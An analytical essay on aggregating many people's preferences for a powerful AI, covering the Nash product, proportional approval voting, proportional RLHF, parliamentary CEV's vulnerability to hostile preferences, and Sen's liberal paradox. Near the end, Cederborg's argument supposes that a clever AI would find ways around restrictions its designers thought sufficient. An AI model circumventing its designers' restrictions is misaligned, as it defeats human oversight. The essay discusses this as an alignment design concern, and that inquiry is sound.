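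The problem doesn't arise for the fund, because the 60 and the 40 have utilities with the same spread. Variance normalisation therefore changes nothing, and A still gets everything.

### The Nash product

The mathematician John Nash proposed another rule in 1950. It starts from a disagreement point, which is what happens if the parties can't agree. The rule takes each person's gain over that point and chooses the outcome with the largest product of gains:

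(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

where dᵢ is what person i gets without an agreement. Suppose the fund goes unspent if the 100 people fail to agree, so that everyone's d is 0. The product is then

x⁶⁰(1 − x)⁴⁰

The product x⁶⁰(1 − x)⁴⁰ peaks where the slope of its logarithm, 60 ln x + 40 ln(1 − x), is zero. At that point 60/x = 40/(1 − x), so x = 0.6 and the 40 get 40 per cent of the fund.

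| Share spent on A | Total utility | Nash product, relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 13% |
| 0.6 | 52 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 54 | 10% |
| 1 | 60 | 0 |

The product is zero at x = 1 because some people gain nothing there, and no gain to the others can offset this.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) lists the four conditions from which Nash derived the rule. The first is that changing the units of someone's utility doesn't change the chosen outcome. The second is that no other available outcome is better for somebody and worse for nobody than the chosen one. The third is that people in identical positions get identical utilities. The fourth is that removing an option the rule would not have chosen doesn't change the choice.

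The condition about units removes Bob's advantage. If he multiplies his utilities by a thousand, the Nash product becomes a thousand times larger for every option, so its maximum stays in the same place. If 500 people share one favourite, and Bob's option is worth no more to them than having no agreement, maximising the Nash product gives that option a 1 in 501 chance, whereas variance normalisation would have made it certain.

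Bargaining doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's, which answers Arrow's worry, but it does require choosing a disagreement point, the outcome if talks fail. If the majority would then decide alone, the 60 would get the whole fund without an agreement. No agreement could leave them better off, so bargaining would give the 40 nothing. Another possible disagreement point is to let one person, drawn at random, decide everything.

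Kaczmarek and colleagues use a baseline in which each party owns a share of the resources. They consider charitable giving by someone unsure which moral theory is right, so the parties are theories rather than people. In their example, Jane is 60 per cent confident in a theory on which a pound spent on deworming does five times as much good as a pound spent on soup kitchens, and 40 per cent confident in a theory on which the reverse is true. If she maximises expected value, she gives everything to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues find a 60 to 40 split more attractive. They explain it by imagining that each theory has a representative who owns a share of the money equal to Jane's confidence in that theory. Neither representative can gain from a trade, so each spends her share on the charity her theory favours.

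In other cases they can gain from bargaining. If Jane is equally torn between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer, giving half her money to fertility treatment and half to contraception achieves nothing according to either theory. Both theories put some value on mosquito nets, so maximising the Nash product puts all her money into nets. If noise from the sports grounds would ruin the concerts, the 60 and the 40 might both prefer a park. Bargaining allows such deals, which a fixed 60–40 split would rule out.

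Bargaining faces what Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds. Suppose two parties with equal claims disagree about two decisions, and each cares much more about a different one. If they bargain over both together, each gets her way on the decision she cares about more. If they bargain over them separately, they have nothing to trade, and each decision comes down to a coin toss. Whoever divides the agenda can therefore change the result. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the parties should bargain over everything the decision-maker can decide now. That seems reasonable for a person writing a cheque, but it would require an AI system that could plan decades ahead to bargain over all those decades at once, including on behalf of people whose wishes will change.

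### The argument from the veil of ignorance

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, argues for the Nash product without starting from negotiation. In his argument, someone chooses x from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which of the 100 people they are. A utilitarian behind the veil would maximise average utility, and an egalitarian would maximise the utility of the worst-off person. Both need a scale for comparing people, and both choose badly if the scale is wrong. The utilitarian would give all the resources to someone who gets enormous utility from every biscuit, and the egalitarian would give them all to someone whom almost nothing can please.

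Garrabrant suggests choosing a scale on which the utilitarian and the egalitarian agree. Here, that means dividing the utilities of the 60 by 0.6 and those of the 40 by 0.4. At x = 0.6, everyone then has a utility of 1. Any other value of x puts somebody below 1, so the egalitarian chooses x = 0.6. The total is 100x + 100(1 − x) = 100 for every x, so the utilitarian also accepts it. In general, if everybody can be made better off than at the zero point, there is a scale on which both views accept the outcome with the largest Nash product. He calls the wider approach geometric rationality, because it averages people's utilities by multiplying them, as a geometric mean does.

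The argument is elegant, but in this example the egalitarian criterion alone determines the choice. The utilitarian criterion doesn't rule that choice out, because we picked a scale on which it wouldn't. That scale also treats a concert-lover with 40 per cent of the fund as being as well off as a sports fan with 60 per cent, which would be odd if we could compare their welfare. Garrabrant thinks we can't, and adds that one might want the Nash product for fairness even if we could.

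Harsanyi also used a veil but reached the opposite result. His impartial observer has an equal chance of being anyone and maximises her expected utility. On the original scale, she expects 0.6 if the whole fund goes to A and 0.52 if the system divides it 60 to 40. The veil therefore makes the choice impartial but doesn't determine how the fund should be divided, because an impartial person may still gamble on being in the majority.

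### The independence objection

The Nash product avoids Harsanyi's conclusion by violating his second assumption, that the collective evaluation follows expected utility theory. It violates the independence axiom, under which adding the same chance of a third option to two others should not change which of them is better.

Suppose a married couple is choosing where to live. She prefers Atlanta and he prefers Boston. His preference is stronger, so between those two they would choose Boston. But they think there is an 80 per cent chance that he will be offered a job in California, which he would like much better than either city and she would like about as much as Boston. They agree to move to California if he gets the offer. Because he will probably get the place he likes most, they also agree to move to Atlanta if he doesn't. The chance of California has reversed their choice between Atlanta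 and Boston.

Once the offer has fallen through, an opponent can try to exploit them by offering to let them switch to Boston for a penny. They would have chosen Boston if California had never come up, but if they accept now, they have paid to undo their own plan. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse, because Atlanta was her share of a fair deal that gave her partner a large chance of something better, and the deal still holds even though he was unlucky.

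One criticism is that the husband could compensate his wife for moving to Boston, which might leave both better off than the agreement does, although some losses are hard to make up for with money. Another is that "Atlanta after he had his chance" and "Atlanta when he never had one" are different outcomes, so a couple who value them differently needn't violate the axiom. A third is that a couple isn't a single agent, so the Nash product is a procedure for reaching decisions, not a new theory of rationality.

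The last criticism seems right, but it weakens the original objection too. If the rule is a procedure for dividing things among different people, it is unclear why it should meet a condition designed for one person's preferences. The economist Peter Diamond criticized Harsanyi's theorem on this point in 1967, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list the rejection of independence among the main objections to its premises. If two people have equal claims to one ticket, tossing a coin seems better than giving the ticket to either person outright, but no rule that satisfies independence can rank the coin toss above both of those outcomes. A system that uses the coin toss must keep to its bargains after the coin has landed, even though the loser can truthfully say that a fresh decision would mean another toss and another even chance for her.

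### What Ruth gets

Suppose 90 of the other 99 people mildly prefer that Ruth have an AI assistant in her house, and the remaining nine don't care. Under majority rule, she gets one by 90 votes to 1.

Summed utility lets her win if her loss is large enough. If the assistant is worth 1 to each of the 90, her loss has to exceed 90. In a town a hundred times larger with the same mix of opinions, nothing in her house would be different, but her loss would have to exceed 9,000.

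Variance normalisation, which gave Bob the world, does little for Ruth. Suppose the options are every combination of answers to the ten public questions and the one about her house. Half of them suit her, so even if she cares about nothing else, her gap can't exceed 2. If each of the 90 cares a tenth as much about her house as about a single public question, their combined weight against her is about 5.7. Normalisation gives Bob's wish much more weight than Ruth's because almost every option frustrates his.

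Under the Nash product, the result depends on what else is being decided. If the system bargains over Ruth's house alone, she gets a 1 in 91 chance of being left alone. It makes no difference that the other 90 people care only mildly, because the rule ignores the units in which each person's utility is measured. Her chances improve if the system also bargains over the ten public questions, where the others have more at stake. In one example, the A side gets its way on six of those questions and the B side on four, Ruth cares only about the house, and the other 90 care about it as little as before. If 54 of them are on the A side and 36 on the B side, her chance rises to about 56 per cent.

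She does even better if the disagreement point already gives her control of her house, as the parties in Kaczmarek and colleagues' model control their own money. The 90 could then install an assistant only if they offered her something she preferred and she accepted.

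## Proportional shares of decisions and of chances

If 60 per cent of a town's residents want a new road to follow one route and 40 per cent want another, the town can't divide the road between them as it could divide a fund. When the road is the only decision, one side gets its route and the other gets nothing. The town can still give each side a proportional share in two ways. It can decide the road together with nine other questions and let the minority get its way on four of the ten, or it can draw lots and give the minority a 40 per cent chance of choosing the route.

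### Justified representation

Much of the theory of sharing decisions comes from committee elections. Suppose voters elect a committee of k members, and each approves as many candidates as she likes. Under approval voting, the k candidates with the most approvals win. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) points out that this can shut out a large minority. If 51 per cent of voters approve the same k candidates and the other 49 per cent approve none of them, they get no seats for the candidates they prefer.

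With k seats for n voters, a group of n/k voters seems large enough to deserve one seat. Aziz and colleagues turn this thought into two conditions:

- Justified representation: if at least n/k voters all approve some candidate in common, at least one of those voters approves a member of the committee.
- Extended justified representation: for any whole number ℓ, if at least ℓ × n/k voters all approve the same ℓ candidates, at least one of those voters approves ℓ or more members of the committee.

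*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) adapts these conditions to a series of T separate decisions. A group agrees on a decision if there is an option that every member approves. If a group of at least ℓ × n/T voters agrees on every decision, at least one member must approve the outcomes of ℓ or more decisions. Groups that agree less often get a smaller guarantee. For example, if 40 of 100 people agreed on only five of ten decisions, at least one of them would have to approve two or more outcomes, because 40 per cent of five is two.

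In the example with 100 people and ten questions, n/T is 10. The 40 agree on all ten questions, so at least one of them must approve of four or more results, and since their preferences are identical, they all do. By the same reasoning, the 60 must approve of at least six. Only a division of six to four meets both requirements.

### Proportional approval voting

If the system counts approvals separately on each question, A wins all ten by 60 to 40. Proportional approval voting, which the Danish polymath Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, gives less weight to voters who have already got results they approve. Each voter adds 1 to the score for the first result she approves, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The combination of results with the highest score wins.

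The kth question that goes to A therefore adds 60/k to the score, and the kth that goes to B adds 40/k:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided for A | 60 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 10 | 8.6 |
| Decided for B | 40 | 20 | 13.3 | 10 | 8 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

The ten largest numbers are the first six for A and the first four for B, so A gets six questions and B gets four. Giving A a seventh question would add 8.6 but take away B's fourth, which is worth 10. Giving B a fifth would add 8 but take away A's sixth, which is also worth 10.

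Aziz and colleagues prove that, among rules of this form, only the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on guarantee extended justified representation. These weights are part of the rule and need not match how much people enjoy their fourth success compared with their first. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k grows roughly like the logarithm of k, so the rule comes close to maximising the Nash product, which also led to a 60 to 40 split of the fund.

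Proportional approval voting requires everyone's views on every question in advance, and with many questions, finding the best combination can take too long to be practical. A system that makes decisions one at a time could instead use a method that the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed in 1894 for parliamentary elections. Each decision creates one unit of "load", which the system divides among the people who approve the result. The system chooses the option that leaves the most heavily loaded of its supporters with the smallest load, so people who have already won many decisions wait while others get a turn. A win for A adds 1/60 to the load of each of its 60 supporters, and a win for B adds 1/40 to the load of each of its 40. After ten questions, A has won six and B four.

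Chandak and colleagues prove that Phragmén's method meets a weaker version of the guarantee, which counts a group as satisfied by a decision if any member approves it. They also cite other researchers' proof that no rule can meet the full version without knowing people's future preferences.

These rules count questions without weighing how much each one matters. If the 40 care mainly about what the schools teach, the system could give them the road, the bus timetable and two decisions about street lamps, and the result would still count as proportional. Whoever writes the agenda can exploit this by splitting an unimportant question into several. Bargaining would let the 40 give up the street lamps in exchange for a say over the schools, but that trade isn't possible under a rule that uses only approvals.

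### One person in a hundred

Ruth is worse off because a group needs at least ten people to get anything from the guarantee, and nobody else shares her wish to keep an assistant out of her house.

Suppose the system adds Ruth's house as an eleventh question. As before, 90 people mildly want her to have an assistant, 54 of them on the A side and 36 on the B side. If A has won six public questions and B four, installing the assistant adds 54/7 + 36/5, or about 14.9, to the score of proportional approval voting. Leaving Ruth alone adds only 1/5, since she and the rest of the 40 on the B side have already won four questions. Even if she had lost every other question, leaving her alone would add only 1.

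More decisions would lower the threshold. With a hundred, n/T would be 1, and someone with a view on every question would be sure of at least one result she approved, though she couldn't choose which one. If Ruth doesn't mind how most of the questions turn out and approves both answers to them, the system will record her as satisfied nearly every time, which leaves her with no claim to the one result she asked for.

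Martin Lackner's work on "perpetual voting" seeks guarantees for individuals. One of his conditions, as Chandak and colleagues describe it, is that each voter approves at least one decision in every period of a fixed length. This is worth having because it would stop the system from ignoring anyone forever, but the decisions a voter approves could all be minor. Ruth could get her way on a bus timetable every year and still have to live with the assistant.

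### Proportional representation for AI

Peters (2024), in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI developers should consider rules of this kind, for example in RLHF. Suppose 60 per cent of the raters strongly dislike emojis and 40 per cent enjoy them. If developers combine the ratings separately for each prompt, the majority wins every time, so all the combined ratings are against emojis. If they treat the prompts as a series and keep track of who has already won, about 40 per cent of the combined ratings should favour emojis. To do this, they would need to know which judgments came from the same rater.

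The proposal suits some disagreements better than others. As Peters acknowledges, raters judge both whether an answer is correct and whether they like it. If 40 per cent of raters have the date of a battle wrong, that doesn't entitle them to 40 per cent of the answers about it. Developers would have to separate questions of fact from questions of taste and value, and people often disagree about which is which. Proportional rules also make most sense where the same choice has to apply to everybody. Emojis don't meet that condition, because a chatbot could use them only with the people who enjoy them.

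Peters also suggests that several language models could write a text together by voting on each word or fragment of a word. A committee might draft a compromise this way, with one model representing each member's views. He sees several difficulties. A model with little weight may start a sentence and lose the vote halfway through it. Language models also choose each word based on the text so far, so a model instructed to add emojis might stop voting for them after a few hundred words without any, because an emoji would now look out of place. In the same way, a model representing a minority can start voting with the majority after repeated losses. Finally, running many models costs many times as much as running one.

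Another use is virtual democracy, in which software learns each person's preferences and votes for her on far more decisions than she could consider herself. Chandak and colleagues tried a version with data from the Moral Machine, a survey that asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. They trained one model for each country, had the models vote on new cases under proportional rules, and compared the results with a single model trained on every country's answers. Where the countries' preferences differed enough, the proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly.

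People may still not want a car to divide its decisions proportionally. Suppose 60 per cent of people would protect pedestrians and 40 per cent would protect passengers. A proportional system could protect pedestrians in six of every ten crashes and passengers in the other four, even if the crashes differed only in whose turn it was to be protected. The passengers and pedestrians who died could fairly complain that the system had treated like cases differently.

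In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) look for a rule that is both consistent and proportional. The rule scores every option's features with the same weights, so they need a way to combine the different weights that people would choose. Averaging them does not guarantee proportionality. If 60 per cent of people hold one set of weights and 40 per cent hold the exact opposite, the average is a scaled-down version of the majority's weights, so it always produces the majority's ranking.

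Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean instead. It treats each set of weights as a direction and picks the direction with the smallest average squared angle to everyone's. In the case of exact opposites, the angle φ from the majority's direction has to minimise

0.6φ² + 0.4(180° − φ)²

which gives φ = 72°. If options are equally likely to lie in any direction, two sets of weights agree on a fraction 1 − φ/180° of all pairs of options, where φ is the angle between them. The angular mean therefore agrees with the majority on 60 per cent of pairs and with the minority on 40 per cent. Baharav and colleagues prove that, for options of this kind, nearly every mixture of opinions gets at least its proportional share. On three sets of real preferences, people agreed so much that averaging worked well too. When the researchers selected data with more disagreement, the angular mean was considerably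 more proportional.

Two sides with exactly opposite preferences also reveal a weakness in the measure. A direction 72° from one side and 108° from the other puts most of its weight on features that neither side cares about, such as the colour of the car, so much of the agreement is luck. A random ranking would agree with each side on half of all pairs, which is more than the minority's proportional share. In this case the rule, though consistent, divides the results between the two sides by something close to a lottery. It does better when opinions are less opposed, because it can then blend them.

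### Lotteries and the moral parliament

An open lottery is simpler. The system could choose the road's route by drawing one of the 100 people at random and letting her decide. The 60 then have a 60 per cent chance of getting their route, and the 40 have a 40 per cent chance. Nobody gains by lying, because the person drawn gets whatever she asks for.

However, a random draw can miss good compromises. Suppose a third route is worth 0.8 to everyone, on a scale where each person's favourite route is worth 1 and the one she opposes is worth 0. The draw is worth 0.6 to each of the 60 and 0.4 to each of the 40, so everyone would be better off with the third route. But the draw would never select it, because it is nobody's favourite.

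In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom combined chance with bargaining in a proposal for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true, and the delegates bargain and vote. Under ordinary majority voting, a theory with 60 per cent of the delegates would never need to bargain. Bostrom's delegates therefore act as if chance will settle the vote, with each option's probability of winning equal to its share of the votes, though in fact the option with the most votes wins. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop several versions of the parliament and prefer one based on this kind of voting, which they call proportional chances voting.

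Arbital's account of CEV applies Bostrom's model to people, with a delegate for each person's idealised wishes. It suggests that animal-rights activists needn't seize control of the system to protect animals. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, and the activists' delegates could use most of their influence on this issue. Ruth's delegate could similarly focus on her house by giving up her say on the road and the schools.

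Thomas Cederborg calls this version parliamentary CEV. In the form he analyses, the delegates hold a single vote on what kind of successor AI to build, because a series of votes could produce a Condorcet cycle. If they fail to agree, they must assume that one person drawn at random will decide everything. This random-dictator baseline protects minorities who only want to be left alone. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* says that in the earlier case, where 51 per cent would mildly like the AI to hurt the other 49 per cent, the majority would now back down at once. Otherwise, the minority would vote for its own favourite outcome and ignore the majority's concerns entirely, which the majority would have to treat as a 49 per cent risk.

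### The advantage of hostile preferences

The same threat also rewards people with hostile preferences, meaning those who want another person to fare badly as an end in itself. Cederborg described the problem in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), and Yudkowsky accepted it in a note he added to Arbital the same year.

Yudkowsky's note supposes that 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad for the others as their best outcome is good. On a scale where nothing at all is worth 0, the best outcome for the 99 per cent is worth 1 and the hell is worth −100. To keep the sum simple, suppose that the 99 per cent all want the same thing. The random-dictator baseline is then worth

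0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

to each of them. Because this is worse than nothing, they would rather let the 1 per cent have every resource in the future than refuse a deal, provided that the 1 per cent did no harm with it.

| Hostile share | Worst outcome for the others | Value of the baseline to the others | The most they would concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −100 | −0.01 | Everything |
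| 0.1% | −100 | 0.899 | About 10% of the future |
| 0.1% | −1,000 | −0.001 | Everything |
| 1% | −10,000 | −99.01 | Everything, and some harm too |

If the hostile group makes up 0.1 per cent of the population instead of 1 per cent, it can no longer demand everything, but it can still demand a tenth of the future, about 100 times its share of the population. If the harm is also ten times worse, the group can again demand everything.

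Cederborg's thought experiment resembles the last row. A few fanatics believe, sincerely and not as a bargaining tactic, that everyone else is a heretic and that an ethical AI would hurt heretics as much as possible. The fanatics' delegates will accept a lesser punishment if it is certain, and the heretics' delegates will vote for it to avoid a small chance of the worst one. With the figures in that row, the heretics' delegates would accept a certain outcome of −99, nearly as bad as Yudkowsky's hell, to avoid a 1 per cent chance of something about 100 times worse. There is no limit to how terrible the lesser punishment can be, as long as the AI can think of something far worse.

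People will not necessarily concede as much as they would be willing to. Suppose 99 ordinary people and one hostile person bargain by the Nash product from this baseline. The hell he wants is worth −100 to the others, but he would accept resources for some harmless purpose of his own instead. If having everything for that purpose were half as good to him as the hell, he would get about 3 per cent of the future, compared with 1 per cent for someone with an unusual but harmless aim. If it were only a fiftieth as good, he would get about half, and if it were a hundredth as good, he would get practically all of it. Yudkowsky's conclusion that the hostile group could take the entire future therefore requires either very hard bargaining or people who want hardly anything except to do harm. But even under a gentler bargaining rule, a hostile person gets a larger share the more strongly he prefers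 doing harm to his harmless purpose.

Bostrom's original parliament has the same flaw in principle. But as Cederborg notes, someone who is unsure about ethics is unlikely to take seriously a moral theory whose aim is to hurt other moral theories. The assumption that no member wants to hurt another was therefore reasonable for one person's doubts, but it became dangerous when CEV applied it to humanity, because among billions of people some will certainly want to hurt others.

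### Attempts to repair the parliament

One reply is that utilities have limits. If no outcome can be worth less than −1, the baseline with 1 per cent of hostile people is worth 0.98, and the others would concede at most 2 per cent of the future. Any limit also weakens Cederborg's argument about the lesser punishment, because nobody would accept a certain outcome near the bottom of the scale to avoid a small chance of the very bottom. But a limit of −100 does not resolve Yudkowsky's case, and a limit of −1 misrepresents anyone who would refuse a coin toss between the best possible life and the worst possible torture, which probably includes most of us. Future minds may be able to enjoy themselves as intensely as people can now suffer, which would make the real utilities less lopsided, but relying on this would be reckless.

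Such people may be rare, and reflection might make them rarer, since some who want heretics punished hold factual beliefs that they would give up if they knew more. But Cederborg's fanatics regard the punishment as a moral duty, and more knowledge might not change their minds. Rarity also doesn't help if the possible harm is proportionally greater. If one person in a million is hostile, or about 8,000 people worldwide, the baseline falls to zero when the harm is about a million times as bad as the best outcome is good. No human could cause that much harm, but a superintelligence might.

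Designers could also exclude the fanatics. Few people would defend them, so the project might not lose much support. It is hard to say who counts as a fanatic, though. Torturers of heretics clearly do, but many people think that murderers deserve to suffer, and some opponents of meat-eating might want meat-eaters punished. Excluding people would also undo the equal votes that made CEV easier to agree on. It seems better to include everyone and disregard some of their wishes. Cederborg's proposal would do this by giving each person influence over which preferences about her the system adopts.

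Dropping the lottery would stop a few cruel fanatics from extorting everyone else, because a delegate with 1 per cent of the votes would no longer have a 1 per cent chance of deciding everything. But it would also remove the threat that protected the 49 per cent. Any majority that held together, even a narrow and only mildly cruel one, could again do whatever it liked to the rest. Fewer people might be in danger than with the lottery, but the 49 per cent would still be among them.

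A fourth repair keeps the lottery but allows delegates to vote only for changes that make nobody worse off, which economists call Pareto improvements. This rules out the hell, which is worse for its victims, but according to *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, it also rules out everything else. Among billions of people, any action will be worse for someone, if only because a fanatic objects to a world in which heretics go unpunished. Cederborg thinks this applies even to doing nothing, but that seems to depend on what inaction is compared with. Compared with a world in which nobody had built the AI, inaction leaves most people about where they would have been. Still, a superintelligence that may only do nothing is hardly worth building, and if the designers ignore the fanatic's objection so that it can act, they are again deciding whose complaints count.

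Changing what happens when the talks fail may be more promising. Yudkowsky agrees that the hostile group's advantage is reason enough not to start from a random dictator. If the AI would do nothing without an agreement, and everyone valued that at 0, the hostile person could not threaten anyone with hell, and the Nash product would give him 1 per cent of the future, like anyone else. But people would not all value it at 0. Someone dying of a disease that the AI could cure needs a deal urgently, while someone healthy and rich can wait. The bargain would therefore favour people who are already comfortable, though that is a much smaller injustice than letting the cruellest people set the terms.

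Lotteries are less dangerous when the options are limited. In the draw for the road, a resident who hates his neighbours has one chance in 100 of choosing between two routes, and neither would do them much harm. In parliamentary CEV, the imagined dictator can decide anything, including what happens to other people's homes and bodies.

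## Control over one's own affairs

Sen proved in 1970 that no rule can guarantee even two people the last word on one matter each and also respect every unanimous wish. This is a problem for an obvious way to limit a system that can decide anything, which is to give each person the last word on her personal matters and use an aggregation rule only for the rest.

### Sen's theorem

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, considers rules that use people's rankings of whole states of society to compare those states collectively. He asks for less than Arrow did. The rule need not produce a full ranking, as long as every set of options contains a best one, meaning one at least as good as each of the others. He then imposes three conditions:

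- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- Weak Pareto principle: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the first is collectively better.
- Minimal liberalism: at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of options. Whichever of the two options such a person prefers is collectively better, whatever everyone else wants.

No rule meets all three. The theorem doesn't assume that the collective ranking of two options is unaffected by what people think of a third, so dropping that condition doesn't help here, though it was the easiest way to avoid Arrow's theorem.

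The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates minimal liberalism with the choice of sleeping on one's left or right side. If two states of society differ only in which side one person sleeps on, her preference should settle which is better. A liberal would want this for everybody and for many choices, but Sen's condition requires it only for two people, with one choice each.

His example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel, and two possible readers, a prude and a man with a taste for such books (the "lewd" reader, as later writers call him). They rank the options as follows:

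| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| Lewd man | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude would rather endure the book himself than let a man he thinks gullible read it. The lewd man enjoys the thought of the prude having to read it.

The only difference between nobody reading the book and the prude reading it is what the prude does, so his preference decides, and he prefers that nobody read it. By the same reasoning, the lewd man reading it is better than nobody reading it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so by the Pareto principle, the prude reading it is better than the lewd man reading it. Each option is therefore worse than one of the others, so none is best.

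The conflict arises because each man cares about what the other reads. If the prude wanted only to avoid the book and the lewd man only to read it, the lewd man would read it and nobody would object. Both men prefer that the prude read it rather than the lewd man, because the prude wants to protect the lewd man from the book and the lewd man wants to tease the prude.

Ruth's case doesn't produce the paradox. Because she objects to having an assistant, her town doesn't unanimously want her to have one, so a rule could leave her house alone and still respect every unanimous wish. The theorem rules out a guarantee to her and at least one other person that holds whatever people come to want.

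The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that Sen was criticising the Pareto principle as a way for a social planner to rank states of society, rather than as part of a voting method. A sovereign AI that ranks possible futures would be such a planner. It could give up the Pareto principle where people agree only because they want to meddle in each other's lives, but it would then sometimes choose an outcome that everyone likes less than another.

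The philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account defines freedom as the absence of domination. List (2004) argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* that this account has nearly the same formal structure as minimal liberalism and conflicts with the Pareto principle in the same way. The conflict may be even harder to escape by assuming that people won't have troublesome preferences, since on the republican view someone isn't free if she is left alone only because her neighbours happen not to be meddlers.

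### Rights as limits, claims and actions

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), thought that matters within a person's rights should not enter the collective ranking. People exercise their rights first, which fixes some features of the world, and collective choice covers whatever remains open. If Ruth refuses the assistant, the system compares only futures in which she doesn't have one. In Sen's example, the prude leaves the book alone and the lewd man reads it.

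Both men would have preferred the prude to read it. Nozick's defender can reply that nobody has wronged them and that they are free to make a deal in which the prude reads the book and the lewd man promises not to. But enforcing the deal would be awkward, because somebody would have to check that the prude was actually reading.

Gibbard kept rights inside the ranking but let people give them up. Karni, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, describes them as alienable rights over particular states of society. The prude has a right to rank "nobody reads it" above "the prude reads it". If he uses that right, the lewd man will use his own and read the book, which is the outcome the prude likes least. Under Gibbard's rule, a person waives a right when using it would lead, through other people's rights and unanimous wishes, to an outcome they like no better than the one they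 were trying to avoid. The prude therefore waives his right and reads the book, which both men prefer to the lewd man reading it.

This restores consistency, but the rule infers the waiver from the prude's preferences, without any action on his part. An AI system using the rule could conclude, without asking Ruth, that she had waived her say over her house, and she would have to trust its model of her and everybody else.

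A different approach defines a right by the actions open to a person. A game form lists the people involved, what each can do, and the outcome of every combination of actions, but not anyone's preferences. Ruth has a right to keep assistants out of her house if she can do something, such as saying no, that keeps them out whatever the others do. Suzumura traces such accounts to Nozick's remarks.

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura argue in *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992) that Sen's definition often conflicts with what we ordinarily mean by a right, and that game forms do better. Suppose two neighbours are each choosing whether to paint their front door white or blue. Ann wants the doors to match and Ben wants them to differ. If each neighbour's preference decides between any two combinations that differ only in the colour of that neighbour's own door, every combination is worse than another,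 because Ben would rather repaint his door when they match and Ann would rather repaint hers when they differ. These rights conflict even without the Pareto principle. Yet if each neighbour paints their own door, we wouldn't say that anyone's rights had been violated, even though one of them dislikes the result.

The game-form account seems closest to what Ruth wants, because it protects her decision rather than her ranking. But it doesn't guarantee that unanimous preferences will prevail. In Sen's example, the lewd man again ends up with the book. The account also leaves open which actions people should be able to take and what consequences may be attached to them. A powerful system could leave Ruth free to refuse an assistant but send no fire engine to any house without one.

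### Influence over preferences about oneself

These accounts protect a person's choices from other people's wishes. Cederborg is more concerned with what the AI itself will want. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* sets out a condition that he thinks any safe sovereign AI must meet: each person has meaningful influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts. He calls this "Self Preference Adoption Decision Influence". His argument takes the position of Steve, an ordinary person with no special influence over the project, and runs roughly as follows:

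1. The AI will adopt preferences about Steve, that is, about what should happen to him.
2. It will take all of these from a group of billions of people, so Steve's own influence over them will be negligible.
3. A clever AI that wants something to happen to Steve will find a way to bring it about, including ways around restrictions that its designers thought sufficient.
4. What matters most for Steve is therefore which preferences about him the AI adopts.
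5. Steve has no reason to expect a goal derived from the whole group to favour helping him over hurting him.
6. Unless he has meaningful influence over those preferences, he should therefore oppose the project.

This doesn't assume that Steve is selfish, since an AI trying to hurt an unselfish man could attack the people or causes he cares about.

The fifth step is too strong as it stands. Most people wish strangers mildly well, and a rule that adds utilities would give weight to Steve's strong wish not to suffer. But Cederborg has shown that several respectable rules can produce very bad outcomes, through a narrow majority or the bargaining advantage of hostile preferences. Steve can reasonably refuse if the possible harm is bad enough, even if he doesn't believe it is likely.

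One could also use the third step to argue against the condition itself, because designers would have to write the condition down too, and a clever AI might find gaps in their wording. Cederborg would answer that the condition works at an earlier stage, since an AI that never comes to want Steve to suffer has no motive to look for gaps. This is a good reason to address the AI's goals as well as its permitted actions, although people who want Steve to suffer would still have a motive to get their wishes past the condition.

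Cederborg claims only that the condition is necessary. An AI that meets it could still be terrible, and he accepts that designers will often find it hard to tell whether a proposal meets it. He still thinks the condition is useful, because designers can reject proposals that clearly fail to meet it.

### Doing what a group wants

Cederborg also argues that no AI that does what a group wants can meet his condition. He imagines Dave, who enjoys cracking his knuckles and wants to keep enjoying it. Billions of other people want him to stop enjoying it. Everyone feels equally strongly and agrees about everything else, including that the group's will is to stop the habit. Nobody has views about autonomy or how to settle disagreements, and the AI can alter Dave without side effects. An AI that does what the group wants will alter Dave, even though giving him meaningful influence over preferences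 about himself would mean leaving him alone.

Many people believe in leaving others alone, and an AI that followed a group with that belief would let Dave crack his knuckles. A defender of CEV might object that the case leaves this out. But Dave would be protected only as long as the others kept their belief. For the same reason, calling the protected version another form of "what the group wants" wouldn't answer Cederborg. If people adopted his condition as a constitution, Dave would be safe only if the AI kept respecting it even after they changed their minds.

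Cederborg thinks people overlook the conflict because they imagine a group with a will of its own that would object if an AI misread it. An individual has a will of her own before anyone extrapolates her wishes, so she can object to the method, but billions of people who disagree have no single will until someone chooses an aggregation rule. Baum reaches a similar conclusion. Even a very wise adviser therefore couldn't discover the correct rule as if solving a technical problem.

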